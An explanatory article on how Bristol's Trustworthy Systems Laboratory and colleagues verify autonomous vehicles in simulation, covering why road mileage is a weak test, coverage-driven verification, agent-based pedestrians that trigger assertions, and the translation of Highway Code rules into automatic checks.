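# Simulation-based verification of autonomous vehicles at Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Laboratory

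## Why test automated driving in simulation, and how is progress measured?

The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory is a computer-science research group at the University of Bristol. It works on verification, which means gaining confidence that a system meets its stated requirements, by mathematical proof or by testing. Many of its methods come from microelectronics, and since the late 2010s it has applied them to autonomous vehicles (AVs), mostly in simulation. Chance, Ghobrial and Eder, whose names recur on the papers, work at Bristol, while Harper, Alam and Pipe are at the University of the West of England (UWE), in the same city.

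Most of this work comes from two projects, CAPRI and ROBOPILOT. The UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and the state innovation agency, Innovate UK, part-funded both. In CAPRI, twenty partners led by the engineering firm AECOM set out to build small passenger pods for places such as airports, hospitals and shopping centres. They planned four trials, the first on private land near Bristol and the last on roads around the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. ROBOPILOT, led by the van maker Arrival, concerned electric delivery vans. According to Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, staff from the two universities were responsible in both projects for devising and running the software that would check the vehicle's decision-making, with extensive use of simulation. The University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)*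 calls the intended product a "Digital MOT", after Britain's annual roadworthiness test. It also describes the underlying problem, which is to decide what body of evidence would justify trusting a large system when nobody can test one completely.

### Why mileage is a weak test

One way to find out whether an AV is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how many miles this would take. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

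Write F for the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of covering n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose an AV is exactly as deadly as the benchmark, so that F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To rule out a vehicle that bad with 95% confidence, the clean run has to be so long that such a vehicle would manage it only one time in twenty:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

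The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is almost equal to −F when F is this small. A fleet with the benchmark death rate would cause three deaths on average over that distance, with about a 5% chance of causing none. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

That calculation assumes nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the same reasoning requires roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that an AV is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) note that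 the UK's death rate per kilometre in 2018 was half the American one, so testing against the UK rate would take twice the distance.

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These are the company's own comparisons, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a similar reduction in injury crashes (81%) over about 50 million driverless miles. Driving enough miles can therefore settle some questions, but it takes far fewer miles for injuries than for deaths because injuries are so much more common. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, 3.9 million injury-free miles would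 be enough for a comparison with the reported injury rate. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a separate result for deaths.

On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, the AV safety researcher Phil Koopman called the 2016 calculation dated because much later work had explored its limits. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the questions and arithmetic had not changed, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before RAND.

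A laboratory that must assess a vehicle before its release cannot rely on road mileage, which accumulates afterwards. This timing is a bigger problem than the number of miles required. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and judges readiness for the road by other means. A new pod for hospital grounds has no driving record and cannot safely acquire one by trial and error. Even after the software is improved, confirming the improvement takes many millions more miles.

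Simulation solves part of this problem. Testers control the road layout, the weather and other road users, and can stage near-collisions as often as needed without hurting anyone. But simulated miles driven at random are mostly as uneventful as real ones, even if a simulator can run billions of them. Testers therefore have to choose which tests to run, and they need a way to tell when they have run enough.

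### How chip designers do it

Chip designers have faced that choice for decades. Chance and colleagues cite a figure of up to 70% for verification's share of the effort of designing a semiconductor, and most verification still happens in simulation. Bristol borrowed a method called coverage-driven verification from chip design. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of the method from Bristol. It also gives a reason to think the method would transfer to robots, since a robot's control software, like a chip, consists of many blocks that are all active at once.

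The engineers start with a plan, which lists the requirements and fixes what will count as coverage, the measure of how much the tests have exercised. They then enclose the system in a testbench, software that stands in for the rest of the universe. It has four parts:

- a test generator, which produces the tests;
- a driver (no relation to the person at the wheel), which turns an abstract instruction such as "pedestrian steps out" into the signals the system would actually receive;
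- a checker, which compares the system's responses with the requirements and flags failures;
- a coverage collector, which records what each test exercised.

Testing then proceeds in a loop. The first tests are usually pseudorandom, so engineers can reproduce them from a stored seed, provided the simulator gives the same result each time (the laboratory later measured whether one simulator does). These tests cover many cases with little effort. Engineers then use the coverage data to find what they missed, and target those gaps by running more random tests, constraining the random choices, or deriving tests from a formal model of the system. They write tests by hand only as a last resort.

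Another test may not close a coverage hole, because the system may have a bug that makes some behaviour unreachable, the requirement may be badly written, or the testbench may be unable to produce the necessary conditions. An engineer has to work out which applies. Researchers have tried to use machine learning to automate the loop from coverage back to test generation, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues thought in 2015 that this remained difficult in practice.

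Chance and colleagues class the AV as a "responder", meaning that it reacts to its surroundings while trying to get somewhere. This complicates testing, because the AV's reactions change what the test has to do next. For example, a tester might script a simulated pedestrian to step off the kerb four seconds into the test. An AV travelling at 9 metres per second will have covered 36 metres by then, and the tester places the pedestrian just far enough ahead for the AV to have barely enough room to stop. If a new version of the software approaches more cautiously, at 6 metres per second, it will have covered only 24 metres, so it has 12 extra metres in which to stop and less speed to lose. The test is now much easier, even though the script ran exactly as written.

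A fixed list of inputs therefore isn't enough. The testbench has to monitor the AV and adjust its inputs in response, which is why the laboratory's simulated pedestrians choose when to cross based on observations of the car.

### What counts as covered

Coverage is always coverage of something, and the choice matters a good deal more than the percentage.

Code coverage, the simplest kind, records which lines of the program have run. If no test has made the AV execute its emergency-braking routine, that routine is reported as uncovered. However, running a line once proves little about whether it is correct, and code coverage can't reveal code that the programmers forgot to write.

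Assertion coverage, which much of the literature calls requirements coverage, is instead based on rules the AV must follow. An assertion is a machine-checkable statement that must hold whenever its precondition is met. For example, if a pedestrian enters the road beyond the AV's stopping distance, the AV must not hit them. This is trivially true on an empty road, so a pass there is meaningless. The collector therefore counts the assertion as covered only when the precondition has been met, whether or not the AV then stops. The laboratory later took similar assertions from the UK Highway Code.

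The other two kinds concern the world outside the car. Chance and colleagues use "scene" for a snapshot of the road and everything on it, "scenario" for a sequence of scenes over time, and "situation" for the conditions that bear on one actor's behaviour at a given moment. Scenario coverage shows which of a chosen set of scenarios the tests have included, such as the AV changing lanes while another car pulls out ahead of it. Situation coverage shows which combinations of conditions the AV has met, such as a roundabout in rain with a cyclist on the left.

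Rob Alexander, Heather Hawkins and Drew Rae at the University of York proposed situation coverage for autonomous robots in a 2015 technical report. Alexander and Hawkins later tried it on a simulated car in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019). The Bristol group noticed that chip designers already had a very similar measure called cross-product coverage, which counts how many of the possible combinations of several variables' values have occurred. The York researchers had arrived at the idea independently and restricted it to events outside the robot. Situation coverage was adopted slowly. Of the 26 publications reviewed in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), twelve used requirements coverage, eight scenario coverage and six situation coverage.

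Full situation coverage means only that the tests have covered every combination on the tester's list. With four junction layouts, three kinds of weather and three kinds of other road user, there are 36 combinations, and a tester who has run them all can report 100% coverage. Adding day and night to the list makes 72 combinations, so the same tests now cover 50%, even though the car hasn't changed. If the list omits horse riders, the coverage figure will not show that they are missing. *Situation hyperspace* (2020), by Zaid Tahir of the University of York, describes designing this list as one of the most challenging parts of the method. Coverage of requirements and scenarios has the same weakness, but it is harder to notice there.

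### A robot that hands things over

Before cars, the Bristol group tried these methods on BERT2, a robot with a humanoid torso and two arms. Its task was to pass an object to a person working beside it. The person activates the robot by voice, the robot picks up the object and holds it out, and the person says they are ready. The robot then checks whether the person is looking, whether they are pulling on the object, and whether their hand is close. It should let go if all three are true and hold on otherwise. The simulated person was a floating head and a hand, and the first study assumed perfect sensors.

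Araiza-Illan and colleagues checked five requirements in three ways. They ran 100 pseudorandom tests, then 100 more with a constraint that made the simulated person start the robot properly, then four generated from a formal model. To generate those four, they used a model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively, to find paths on which a given requirement applied. They then removed the robot's part from each path and used the rest as a script for the person.

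The four scripted tests triggered all five assertions. The 200 random tests did not trigger the most basic one, which checks that the robot releases the object when all three readings are right. The robot never handed over an object in those 200 tests, and code coverage also showed that the lines for releasing it had not run.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), a follow-up by the same four researchers, added speed limits and cross-product coverage. The researchers listed 33 combinations of human and robot actions, 20 of which should be reachable if the code was correct. A first batch of 100 random tests reached seven. In 55 of those tests, the person never managed to switch the robot on. The researchers then aimed 340 model-based tests at the gaps, and together the tests reached all 20. The batches differed too much in size for a fair comparison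 of the two methods, but the results do show that coverage gaps can be used to direct further tests.

Testing against the new requirements also revealed real faults. The robot broke its 250 millimetres per second speed limit in every test, so the assertions that checked this limit had full coverage and a 100% failure rate. In one of four new model-based tests, the robot hit the person while moving too fast, which had not happened in any random test.

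Random testing can find faults that model-based tests miss. For example, the gripper must not close when a human hand is too near. All four model-based tests triggered this rule and passed. The unconstrained random tests triggered it in only 46 of 100 runs, but they found two violations. The model had the person follow the protocol, and the fault appeared when the person didn't. Stopping after the four model-based tests, which had reached full assertion coverage, would have missed it.

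BERT2's control program had about 210 lines, so the researchers could model it by hand. A car in traffic would need a much larger model, and the people around it do not follow an agreed protocol. In 2016, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder replaced the formal model with more flexible software agents that hold beliefs about their surroundings, have goals, and choose plans accordingly. In her slides for *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder reports that the agent models were smaller and more intuitive to write than the earlier ones, with coverage as good or better. When the group began working on AVs, it used agents as pedestrians.

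## Do simulated pedestrians that react to the car make better tests?

Chance and colleagues presented their pedestrian experiment at a conference on AI testing in April 2020. They simulated a straight street 99 metres long, with two 6-metre lanes and a 3-metre pavement on each side. A grid of 1.5-metre cells covers the street, and the simulation advances in one-second ticks. The AV drives along the left-hand lane at 9 metres per second, or six cells per tick, so it reaches the far end after eleven ticks. It never brakes or turns. Between one and twenty pedestrians start at random places on the pavements and move about one cell per tick. There is no other traffic.

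The pedestrians' job is to trigger a single assertion, the one about people who step out beyond the AV's stopping distance.

That distance is 12 metres at 20 miles per hour, roughly the AV's speed. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that, braking can't prevent a collision, so the test is of little use for judging the software. The next 9 metres, from 12 to 21 metres ahead of the AV, form the precondition zone. At 9 metres per second, the AV is between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds away from any point in the zone. The AV moves 9 metres per tick, which is the length of the zone, so each spot in its path lies inside the zone for exactly one tick.

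A run succeeds and ends when a pedestrian enters the zone. It fails if the AV reaches the end of the road first. Test accuracy is the share of runs that succeed. The researchers excluded starting places from which no pedestrian could reach the AV's path in time, ran each setting 1,000 times, and used the same list of starting places for every behaviour.

### Four ways to cross a road

They compared four behaviours:

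- Random: at each tick the pedestrian stands still or takes a step forward, backward, left or right.
- Constrained random: the pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses at a random moment.
- Proximity: the pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses once the AV is within 15 cells, counted along the grid lines. That is 22.5 metres, slightly beyond the far edge of the zone.
- Election: as proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest to the AV crosses.

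The researchers wrote the behaviours in Jason, a system for programming belief-desire-intention agents, the kind the group had used in its robot tests. Desires are the agent's goals, and an intention is a plan it has adopted. A proximity pedestrian might believe that the AV is 14 cells away and have the goal of entering the precondition zone, so it adopts a plan to cross.

With three pedestrians on the street, the results were as follows. The runs per successful test are simply one divided by the accuracy.

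| Behaviour | Test accuracy | Runs per successful test | Agents' CPU time | Ticks to a successful test | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 2.3 | 0.09 s | 9.11 | 23 |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | 1.8 | 0.08 s | 8.83 | 82 |
| Proximity | 85.5% | 1.2 | 0.37 s | 6.79 | 86 |
| Election | 71.7% | 1.4 | 0.49 s | 6.59 | 235 |

In the headline result, proximity pedestrians, which react to the car, are twice as accurate as random ones. Constrained random pedestrians are a fairer comparison because they also walk along the pavement and then cross, and differ from proximity pedestrians only in ignoring the car. Against these, reacting to the car raises accuracy from 56.0% to 85.5% and takes four more lines of code.

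Proximity behaviour also takes about four times as much processor time as random behaviour. If a failed run uses as much processor time as a successful one, random pedestrians need about 0.21 seconds per successful test, against 0.43 for proximity. But the simulator has to run as well, and a failed run lasts the full eleven ticks, so random behaviour uses about 24 ticks per successful test and proximity about 9. On these figures, proximity needs less total computing time once the simulator takes more than about 15 milliseconds to compute a tick. A detailed three-dimensional simulator takes much longer than that to simulate a second of driving.

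### Crowds and realism

The advantage shrinks as the number of pedestrians grows. Suppose, as a rough model, that pedestrians act independently and each has a chance p of reaching the zone. Then the probability that at least one of n pedestrians reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The three-pedestrian results imply a p of about 17% for random and 47% for proximity. With ten pedestrians, the formula gives 84% for random and over 99% for proximity. With twenty, it gives 98% and practically 100%, so proximity adds almost nothing. Chance and colleagues saw the same convergence in their runs from about ten pedestrians upwards. Election falls behind proximity as pedestrians are added because it allows only one attempt per run.

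A tester could therefore get good accuracy by filling the street with aimless people, but the AV would then be driving through a crowd wandering in the road. To account for this, the researchers scored each pedestrian, deducting one point per tick and another five for each tick spent in the road, and adding 100 for entering the zone. The best possible score is 94, for a pedestrian who starts beside the zone and steps straight in. Scores were similar with one pedestrian, but as more were added, the directed behaviours scored higher than the others.

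This is a weak measure of realism. It is based on the observation that people mostly cross roads instead of walking in them, and the researchers did not compare their agents with recordings of real pedestrians. Agents earn most of their points for producing a useful test, which has nothing to do with natural behaviour. A proximity pedestrian also steps out because a car is near, which is when most people wait. Chance and colleagues consider proximity less realistic than election, since several people may walk out at once, but they found no significant difference between the two behaviours' scores.

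### Pedestrians that learn

In the conference talk *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification*, Chance (2022) presented a pedestrian that works out its own timing. It uses Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The pedestrian relies on features such as whether the AV is approaching, rather than memorising every position on the street, and it learns within about ten runs.

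The Q-learning pedestrian reached 94.4% accuracy but used 1.71 seconds of CPU time, 19 times as much as the random pedestrian. By the same calculation as before, it saves less than one tick per successful test compared with the proximity pedestrian, but uses about 1.4 seconds more CPU time. It therefore saves time overall only if the simulator takes about two seconds or more per tick. A better argument for learning is that testers can direct the agent at another assertion by changing its goal, without writing a new behaviour.

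Chance's software also learned where pedestrians should start, using a map of promising places built from earlier successes. Accuracy rose by 5.0% for random pedestrians, 10.8% for proximity and 13.3% for election. A good starting place apparently helps most when the pedestrian also sets off at the right time. CPU time rose by roughly half for proximity and two-fifths for election.

The group then replaced the grid with CAV-Gym, its open-source simulator. CAV-Gym is still two-dimensional, but road users move continuously, the braking zone changes with the AV's speed, and a bus stop can hide a pedestrian from view. The group planned to train agents quickly there and then move them into CARLA, an open-source three-dimensional driving simulator. Chance reports that the group did this with the real controller of the CAPRI pod, though his slides don't include a count of faults found in it.

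### High coverage, few useful tests

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, also at Bristol, took the comparison further in CAV-Gym. He tested six types of pedestrian in groups of one to five, with five runs of 100 tests each. Five of the types were those already described, and the new one used model predictive control. At each step, such an agent forecasts what will happen over a short period and chooses the path with the lowest cost. Franco-Vivo defined the cost as

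w₁ ∫ ‖P(t) − C(t)‖ dt + w₂ × (time in the road) + w₃ × (number of changes of direction),

where P is the pedestrian's position, C is the car's, and the weights w set the balance. The integral draws the pedestrian towards the car, while the rest of the formula discourages loitering in the road and zigzagging.

| Pedestrian | Accuracy, one pedestrian | Accuracy, five pedestrians | CPU time, one pedestrian |
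|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% | 2.8 ms |
| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 5.0 ms |
| Predictive control | 14.1% | 37.0% | 10.3 ms |

These percentages are not comparable with those of 2020. Pedestrians in CAV-Gym move through continuous space, and the random ones usually repeat their last action, whereas the earlier ones picked a new action every second. These differences change how often a pedestrian ends up in the zone. The pattern still carries over. Proximity beat random by about three to one with a single pedestrian and by 1.7 to one with five. With 500 tests per entry, the gap between Q-learning and predictive control is small enough that it could be due to chance. Predictive control had the best realism score, on a scoring system similar to the earlier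 one, but needed twice as much computation as Q-learning.

Franco-Vivo also measured situation coverage and action coverage, which reflects how varied the pedestrians' actions were. Random pedestrians had very high coverage on both measures but the lowest accuracy, because they did many different things mostly where the car would never have to respond. Stopping each test at the first success sharpened the contrast, since pedestrians who reached the zone quickly had less time to get into new situations. Choosing a test generator by coverage alone would have meant choosing the one that produced the fewest useful tests. Counting only situations in which the assertion's precondition held would avoid part of this problem.

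### Do well-timed pedestrians find faults?

Accuracy has a similar limitation, because a test can reach a precondition without finding a fault. In the 2020 experiment, the AV never braked or steered, so it had no collision-avoidance software that could be faulty. Chance and colleagues state that they did not consider whether the AV passed or failed, and Franco-Vivo did not consider it either. A pedestrian in the zone creates an opportunity for a fault to appear, but 855 pedestrians who all step out in much the same way may exercise only the same few lines of braking code.

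An experiment at York shows how poorly such a measure can reflect what it stands for. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander planted seven faults in a simulated car's software, such as halving the range at which it looked for road markings. They classified road maps by three distances, each with six levels, giving 216 situations. One generator ran a random map only if it represented a new situation, while the other ran every map it produced, and both had the same amount of computing time.

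The selective generator reached about 80% situation coverage and the random one 36%, but both found all seven faults. Each map revealed an average of 5.05 faults with selective generation and 4.50 with random generation. In further runs, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often faults were found.

Hawkins and Alexander attribute this result to software that was too simple and faults that were too easy to find. Even with no planted fault, about a third of runs included an accident, so they used only the seven of their twenty faults that would stand out from this accident rate. They expected coverage to matter more for mature software with subtler faults.

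Their colleagues have tested part of that explanation. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a coverage-driven generator in CARLA and planted three faults in the car's object detection. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, made those faults milder, expecting coverage-driven generation to do better this time, but random generation still revealed more. The car relied on one camera and a simple algorithm, so nobody has yet tried the mature software that Hawkins and Alexander had in mind.

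None of the York experiments used road users that try to make the car under test fail. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) did, with one hostile car on a simulated two-lane highway. It counted only valid failures, meaning collisions in which the hostile car had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. This is much like the rule behind Bristol's precondition zone. Each method had 4,000 test runs.

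A genetic algorithm that fixed the hostile car's moves in advance found more valid failures than a reactive agent rewarded for any collision. So reacting to the car under test was no advantage when the agent had the wrong goal. A reactive agent rewarded only for valid failures found more of them than either. When the researchers also searched for good starting positions and speeds, they found 60–70% more failures. They found about 200 distinct failures in total for each of two driving programs. These fell into about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes into a neighbouring car. Both programs were small, and the simulator was two-dimensional.

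In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic target, the open-source driving system Apollo in CARLA, surrounded by 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Road users following action sequences chosen by a genetic algorithm caused safety violations in 16–24% of runs, depending on the simulated town. Road users with learned, reactive behaviour did so in 15–25%, which is no real improvement. Learning the starting positions helped more. In an existing method where road users continually steer towards a collision, replacing random starts with learned ones raised the violation rate from 15–26% to 18–30%, although the gain was not statistically significant in two of the four towns. The violations include crossing a solid line and stopping for no reason, as well as crashes.

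Some failures of this kind also occur outside the simulator. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two generated scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs in which a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, even though the testers had limited its speed. Without ordinary scenarios for comparison, it is hard to know how much the generator helped expose these failures.

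A test that produces more failures is not always better, because the pedestrian may be at fault. Wang, Dogar and colleagues at the University of Leeds compared CARLA's standard pedestrian with one based on human perception and decision-making in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026). The same two driving systems hit the standard pedestrian several times at a zebra crossing but never hit the human-like one. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) also reports fewer collisions with its pedestrian than with CARLA's.

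Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst timing for each of 100 simulated individuals. For eight of them, the car and the pedestrian passed the same spot less than 1.5 seconds apart. Adjusting the car's braking distance for these eight removed the close calls and cut sudden speed changes from 83% of runs to 17%. Adjusting it for an exaggerated jaywalker also removed the close calls, but the car then braked so early that it lost five times as much time, with sudden speed changes in 38% of runs. Bristol's proximity pedestrian, which crosses whenever a car comes within 22.5 metres, could also make a car brake too early if developers used it to tune the car as well as test it.

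## How can Highway Code rules become automatic checks?

The pedestrian experiments used a single assertion, which the researchers wrote for the purpose. A car on British roads must follow many more rules, and the Highway Code, the government's handbook for road users, sets out about 300 of them. Harper, Chance and colleagues, from the same Bristol and UWE group, devised a procedure for turning such rules into assertions. They posted it in November 2021 and revised it in 2022.

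The Highway Code is hard to turn into automatic checks because it was written for people. Under Rule 162, drivers should make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. Most learners understand the phrase after some practice, but it doesn't specify anything a computer can measure.

### From a sentence to a query

Someone first picks out the parts of a rule that an observer could check and restates them as logical conditions on positions, speeds and times.

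During a test, the simulator records every road user's position at each time step. The group loads this record into a spatial database, which mapmakers use for tasks such as finding every house within 50 metres of a river. The database stores vehicles, lanes and road markings as shapes on a map, so it can calculate how far apart two of them are or whether they overlap. The logical statement becomes a database query that returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, testers can go to the relevant time step and look for the cause. They can also write new queries later and run them on old recordings without repeating the simulation.

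Many of these queries concern a particular moment, such as the time step at which the AV crosses the centre line to overtake. The group calls this moment the assertion's reference point. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, sort assertions into four types, according to when the condition has to hold:

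- Invariant: at every time step in the recording. For example, the AV never exceeds the speed limit.
- Execution condition: at the reference point. As the AV crosses the line into a side road, no pedestrian is in the road immediately in front of it.
- Precondition: in the steps before the reference point. The AV was already indicating left when it passed the sign for the turning.
- Postcondition: in the steps after it. Having overtaken, the AV moves back to the left without cutting in.

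"Precondition" means something different here than it did in the pedestrian experiments, where it meant the circumstances in which an assertion applies. Those circumstances still matter, and "trigger" is a clearer word for them.

Each check needs a trigger that limits it to situations where the rule applies, or a sensible rule will give absurd results. The Code tells drivers to stay behind cyclists at junctions, and one of the checks for a left turn is whether the car did so. This can't be answered if there was no cyclist, so the query must first confirm that one was present as the car approached, and only then check the car's position. Overtaking is a clearer example. An overtaking car needs a long stretch of empty road between itself and oncoming traffic, but a car in its own lane routinely passes oncoming traffic a metre or two away. If the overtaking check ran at every time step, an AV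 would fail it on almost any two-way street.

### Too close, and sufficiently clear

Some rules need little more than a numeric threshold to become automatic checks. Rule 163 tells drivers who intend to overtake to "not get too close" to the vehicle in front. Harper and colleagues translate this into a distance test, which the query applies as the AV crosses the centre line.

Stopping distance gives a reasonable idea of what "too close" means. The group calculates it as

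SD = 0.300v + 0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²,

where v is the speed in miles per hour and SD is in metres. The first term is the thinking distance, which the car covers before the brakes come on, and the other three give the braking distance. At 25 mph, the thinking distance is 7.5 metres and the braking distance is 0.058 − 0.275 + 9.375 ≈ 9.2 metres, for a total of about 16.7 metres. A strip of road that long and as wide as the vehicle forms its danger space. Anything inside the strip is too close for the vehicle to stop in time, and a spatial database can easily test whether another road user's shape overlaps it.

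The formula gives distances slightly shorter than the stopping distances printed in the Code. At 20 mph it gives 11.8 metres against the Code's 12, and at 70 mph it gives 93.8 against 96. Rounding the last coefficient to three decimal places could explain the difference, since it can shift the result by up to 2.5 metres at 70 mph. The first term, 30 centimetres per mile per hour, corresponds to a human driver's reaction time of about 0.67 seconds. An AV may react faster or slower, so testers have to decide whether its own reaction time should count.

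"Sufficiently clear ahead" in Rule 162 is harder, because the distance depends on what the AV is about to do. Here the group models the manoeuvre. The AV pulls out, passes the slower vehicle and cuts back in, and the road has to stay clear until it has finished. In its simplest form, the calculation is

D = (speed of the AV + speed of the oncoming car) × T + a safety margin,

where T is the time the AV spends on the wrong side of the road. All three phases contribute to T, and so does the way the AV drives. A relaxed driver pulls out gently and leaves plenty of room before moving back, while an aggressive one is in and out quickly. If both cars are travelling at 25 mph, every extra second in the opposite lane adds 22 metres to the clear road required.

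### The same overtake, passed and failed

Harper and colleagues tried their checks on three simulated overtakes in CARLA, with the oncoming car 76.43, 58.33 and 35.63 metres away. They compared each distance with those required for relaxed, nominal and aggressive overtaking.

Aggressive overtaking required 40.02 metres. Two runs met this, with 36.41 and 18.31 metres to spare, but one with 35.63 metres available fell short by 4.39 metres. That run must also fail the relaxed and nominal checks, because gentler overtaking needs more road.

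The run at 58.33 metres shows how much the assumed driving style matters. The recorded distance is the same in every check, but the threshold changes because each style implies a different time in the opposite lane. With both cars at 25 mph, an overtake that took 0.8 seconds longer would use up the whole 18.31-metre margin. The verdict therefore applies to the run only under the assumed style, so a report that gives a "pass" without naming the style is incomplete.

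It also matters who picks the style, because an AV tested against the style it actually uses faces a lower pass mark if it swerves and accelerates harder, even though such a test seems fair. Separate assertions would have to limit the harsh acceleration and cutting in that made the manoeuvre quick. Close results also need some caution, because CARLA does not always reproduce a run exactly.

The group also applied its checks to dashcam footage of an overtake in which an oncoming car appears about six seconds into the manoeuvre. According to the paper's text, all four checks failed, but its results table shows three failures and one pass. The table is more specific, so three is the better figure.

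This single clip can't show how often the checks would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it does show that the method can work on a recording made outside a simulator. It also exposes a problem that is easy to miss in simulation, which is that the driver had to decide before the oncoming car came into view, whereas a query run afterwards can use the whole recording. Under Rule 166, drivers should not overtake where they cannot see far enough ahead to be sure it is safe, such as when a bend or the brow of a hill blocks their view, even if the road beyond is empty. A fair check of the decision to overtake would therefore measure how much clear road the AV could see when it pulled out. A simulator's record of every vehicle's position doesn't by itself include that measurement, so a check based only on positions would pass an AV that overtook without a clear view and happened to meet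 no oncoming traffic.

### Where people have to decide

According to the *CAV safety benchmarking report 2021* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, guidance written for human drivers lacks the precision engineers need, while mathematical rules that guarantee collision avoidance miss some of what counts as good driving. The report suggests combining the two.

An automatic check needs specific numbers, and the Code sometimes gives more than one to choose from. Rule 126 gives the overall stopping distance as the safe minimum gap, but it also gives a minimum of two seconds on high-speed roads. At 60 mph the stopping distance is 73 metres, but a car covers only 54 metres in two seconds. At that speed, an AV following 60 metres behind another car would pass a check based on the two-second gap and fail one based on stopping distance, even though both checks follow Rule 126.

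Translation can also unintentionally narrow a rule. Under Rule 170, as revised in 2022, turning drivers should give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross". Schwammberger and colleagues' example execution condition checks only for a pedestrian in the road immediately in front of the vehicle. An AV that turned without giving way to someone waiting at the kerb would therefore pass the check. A second assertion could cover this case, but it would need a definition of "waiting" that distinguishes pedestrians who intend to cross from people standing at the kerb for other reasons.

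Harper and colleagues rely on people to read each translation and confirm that it matches the rule. This should catch a missing clause or a reversed inequality. It is less likely to catch a wrong threshold that looks reasonable, because the reviewer has nothing in the Code to compare it with. The queries could be tested independently on recordings that driving examiners had already marked. A query whose results repeatedly differed from the examiners' marks would need to be rechecked.

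Some rules cannot be checked by this method at all. Under the Code, drivers should use their mirrors, glance into the blind spot and make sure that a gap is suitable. If the gap is suitable, a car that checked it looks the same from outside as one that didn't. Testers with access to the AV's internal logs could see whether it had detected the relevant vehicle, but logs are a different kind of evidence, and their form depends on how the manufacturer built the software.

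A car can also pass every overtaking check by never overtaking, even if it follows a tractor for ten miles. Harper and colleagues therefore analyse both safety and what they call mission performance, which is how well the AV progresses on its journey. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), the transport journalist Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, describes overtaking a test vehicle in London. It had stopped in the middle of a one-lane street, apparently unable to decide whether a car that was parking was in its way. A check on safe distances would not flag this. Testers can add a limit on how long an AV should wait in such cases, but that is another number the Code doesn't supply.

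### Proofs and language models

Checking recordings tests only what happened in them. Formal verification can prove that a design obeys a rule in every situation its model allows, and Schwammberger and colleagues propose using both methods. Engineers usually prove one property at a time, so a car may satisfy each rule separately and still get into difficulty when several apply at once. Simulation can check all the assertions together. Engineers can use the proofs to choose what to test, especially situations at the limits of the proofs' assumptions and those where two rules require different actions. The paper sets out a plan but does not report an experiment.

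Proofs have the same translation problem. Schwammberger and colleagues use a spatial logic in which a safe gap for a car E is

sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size of E,

which means that the space is empty and its length ℓ is at least the length of the car. By that definition, a 4.5-metre car has a safe gap of 4.5 metres in moving traffic. The researchers plan to add timing later, and until they do, a proof that the car always waits for a "safe gap" would guarantee very little.

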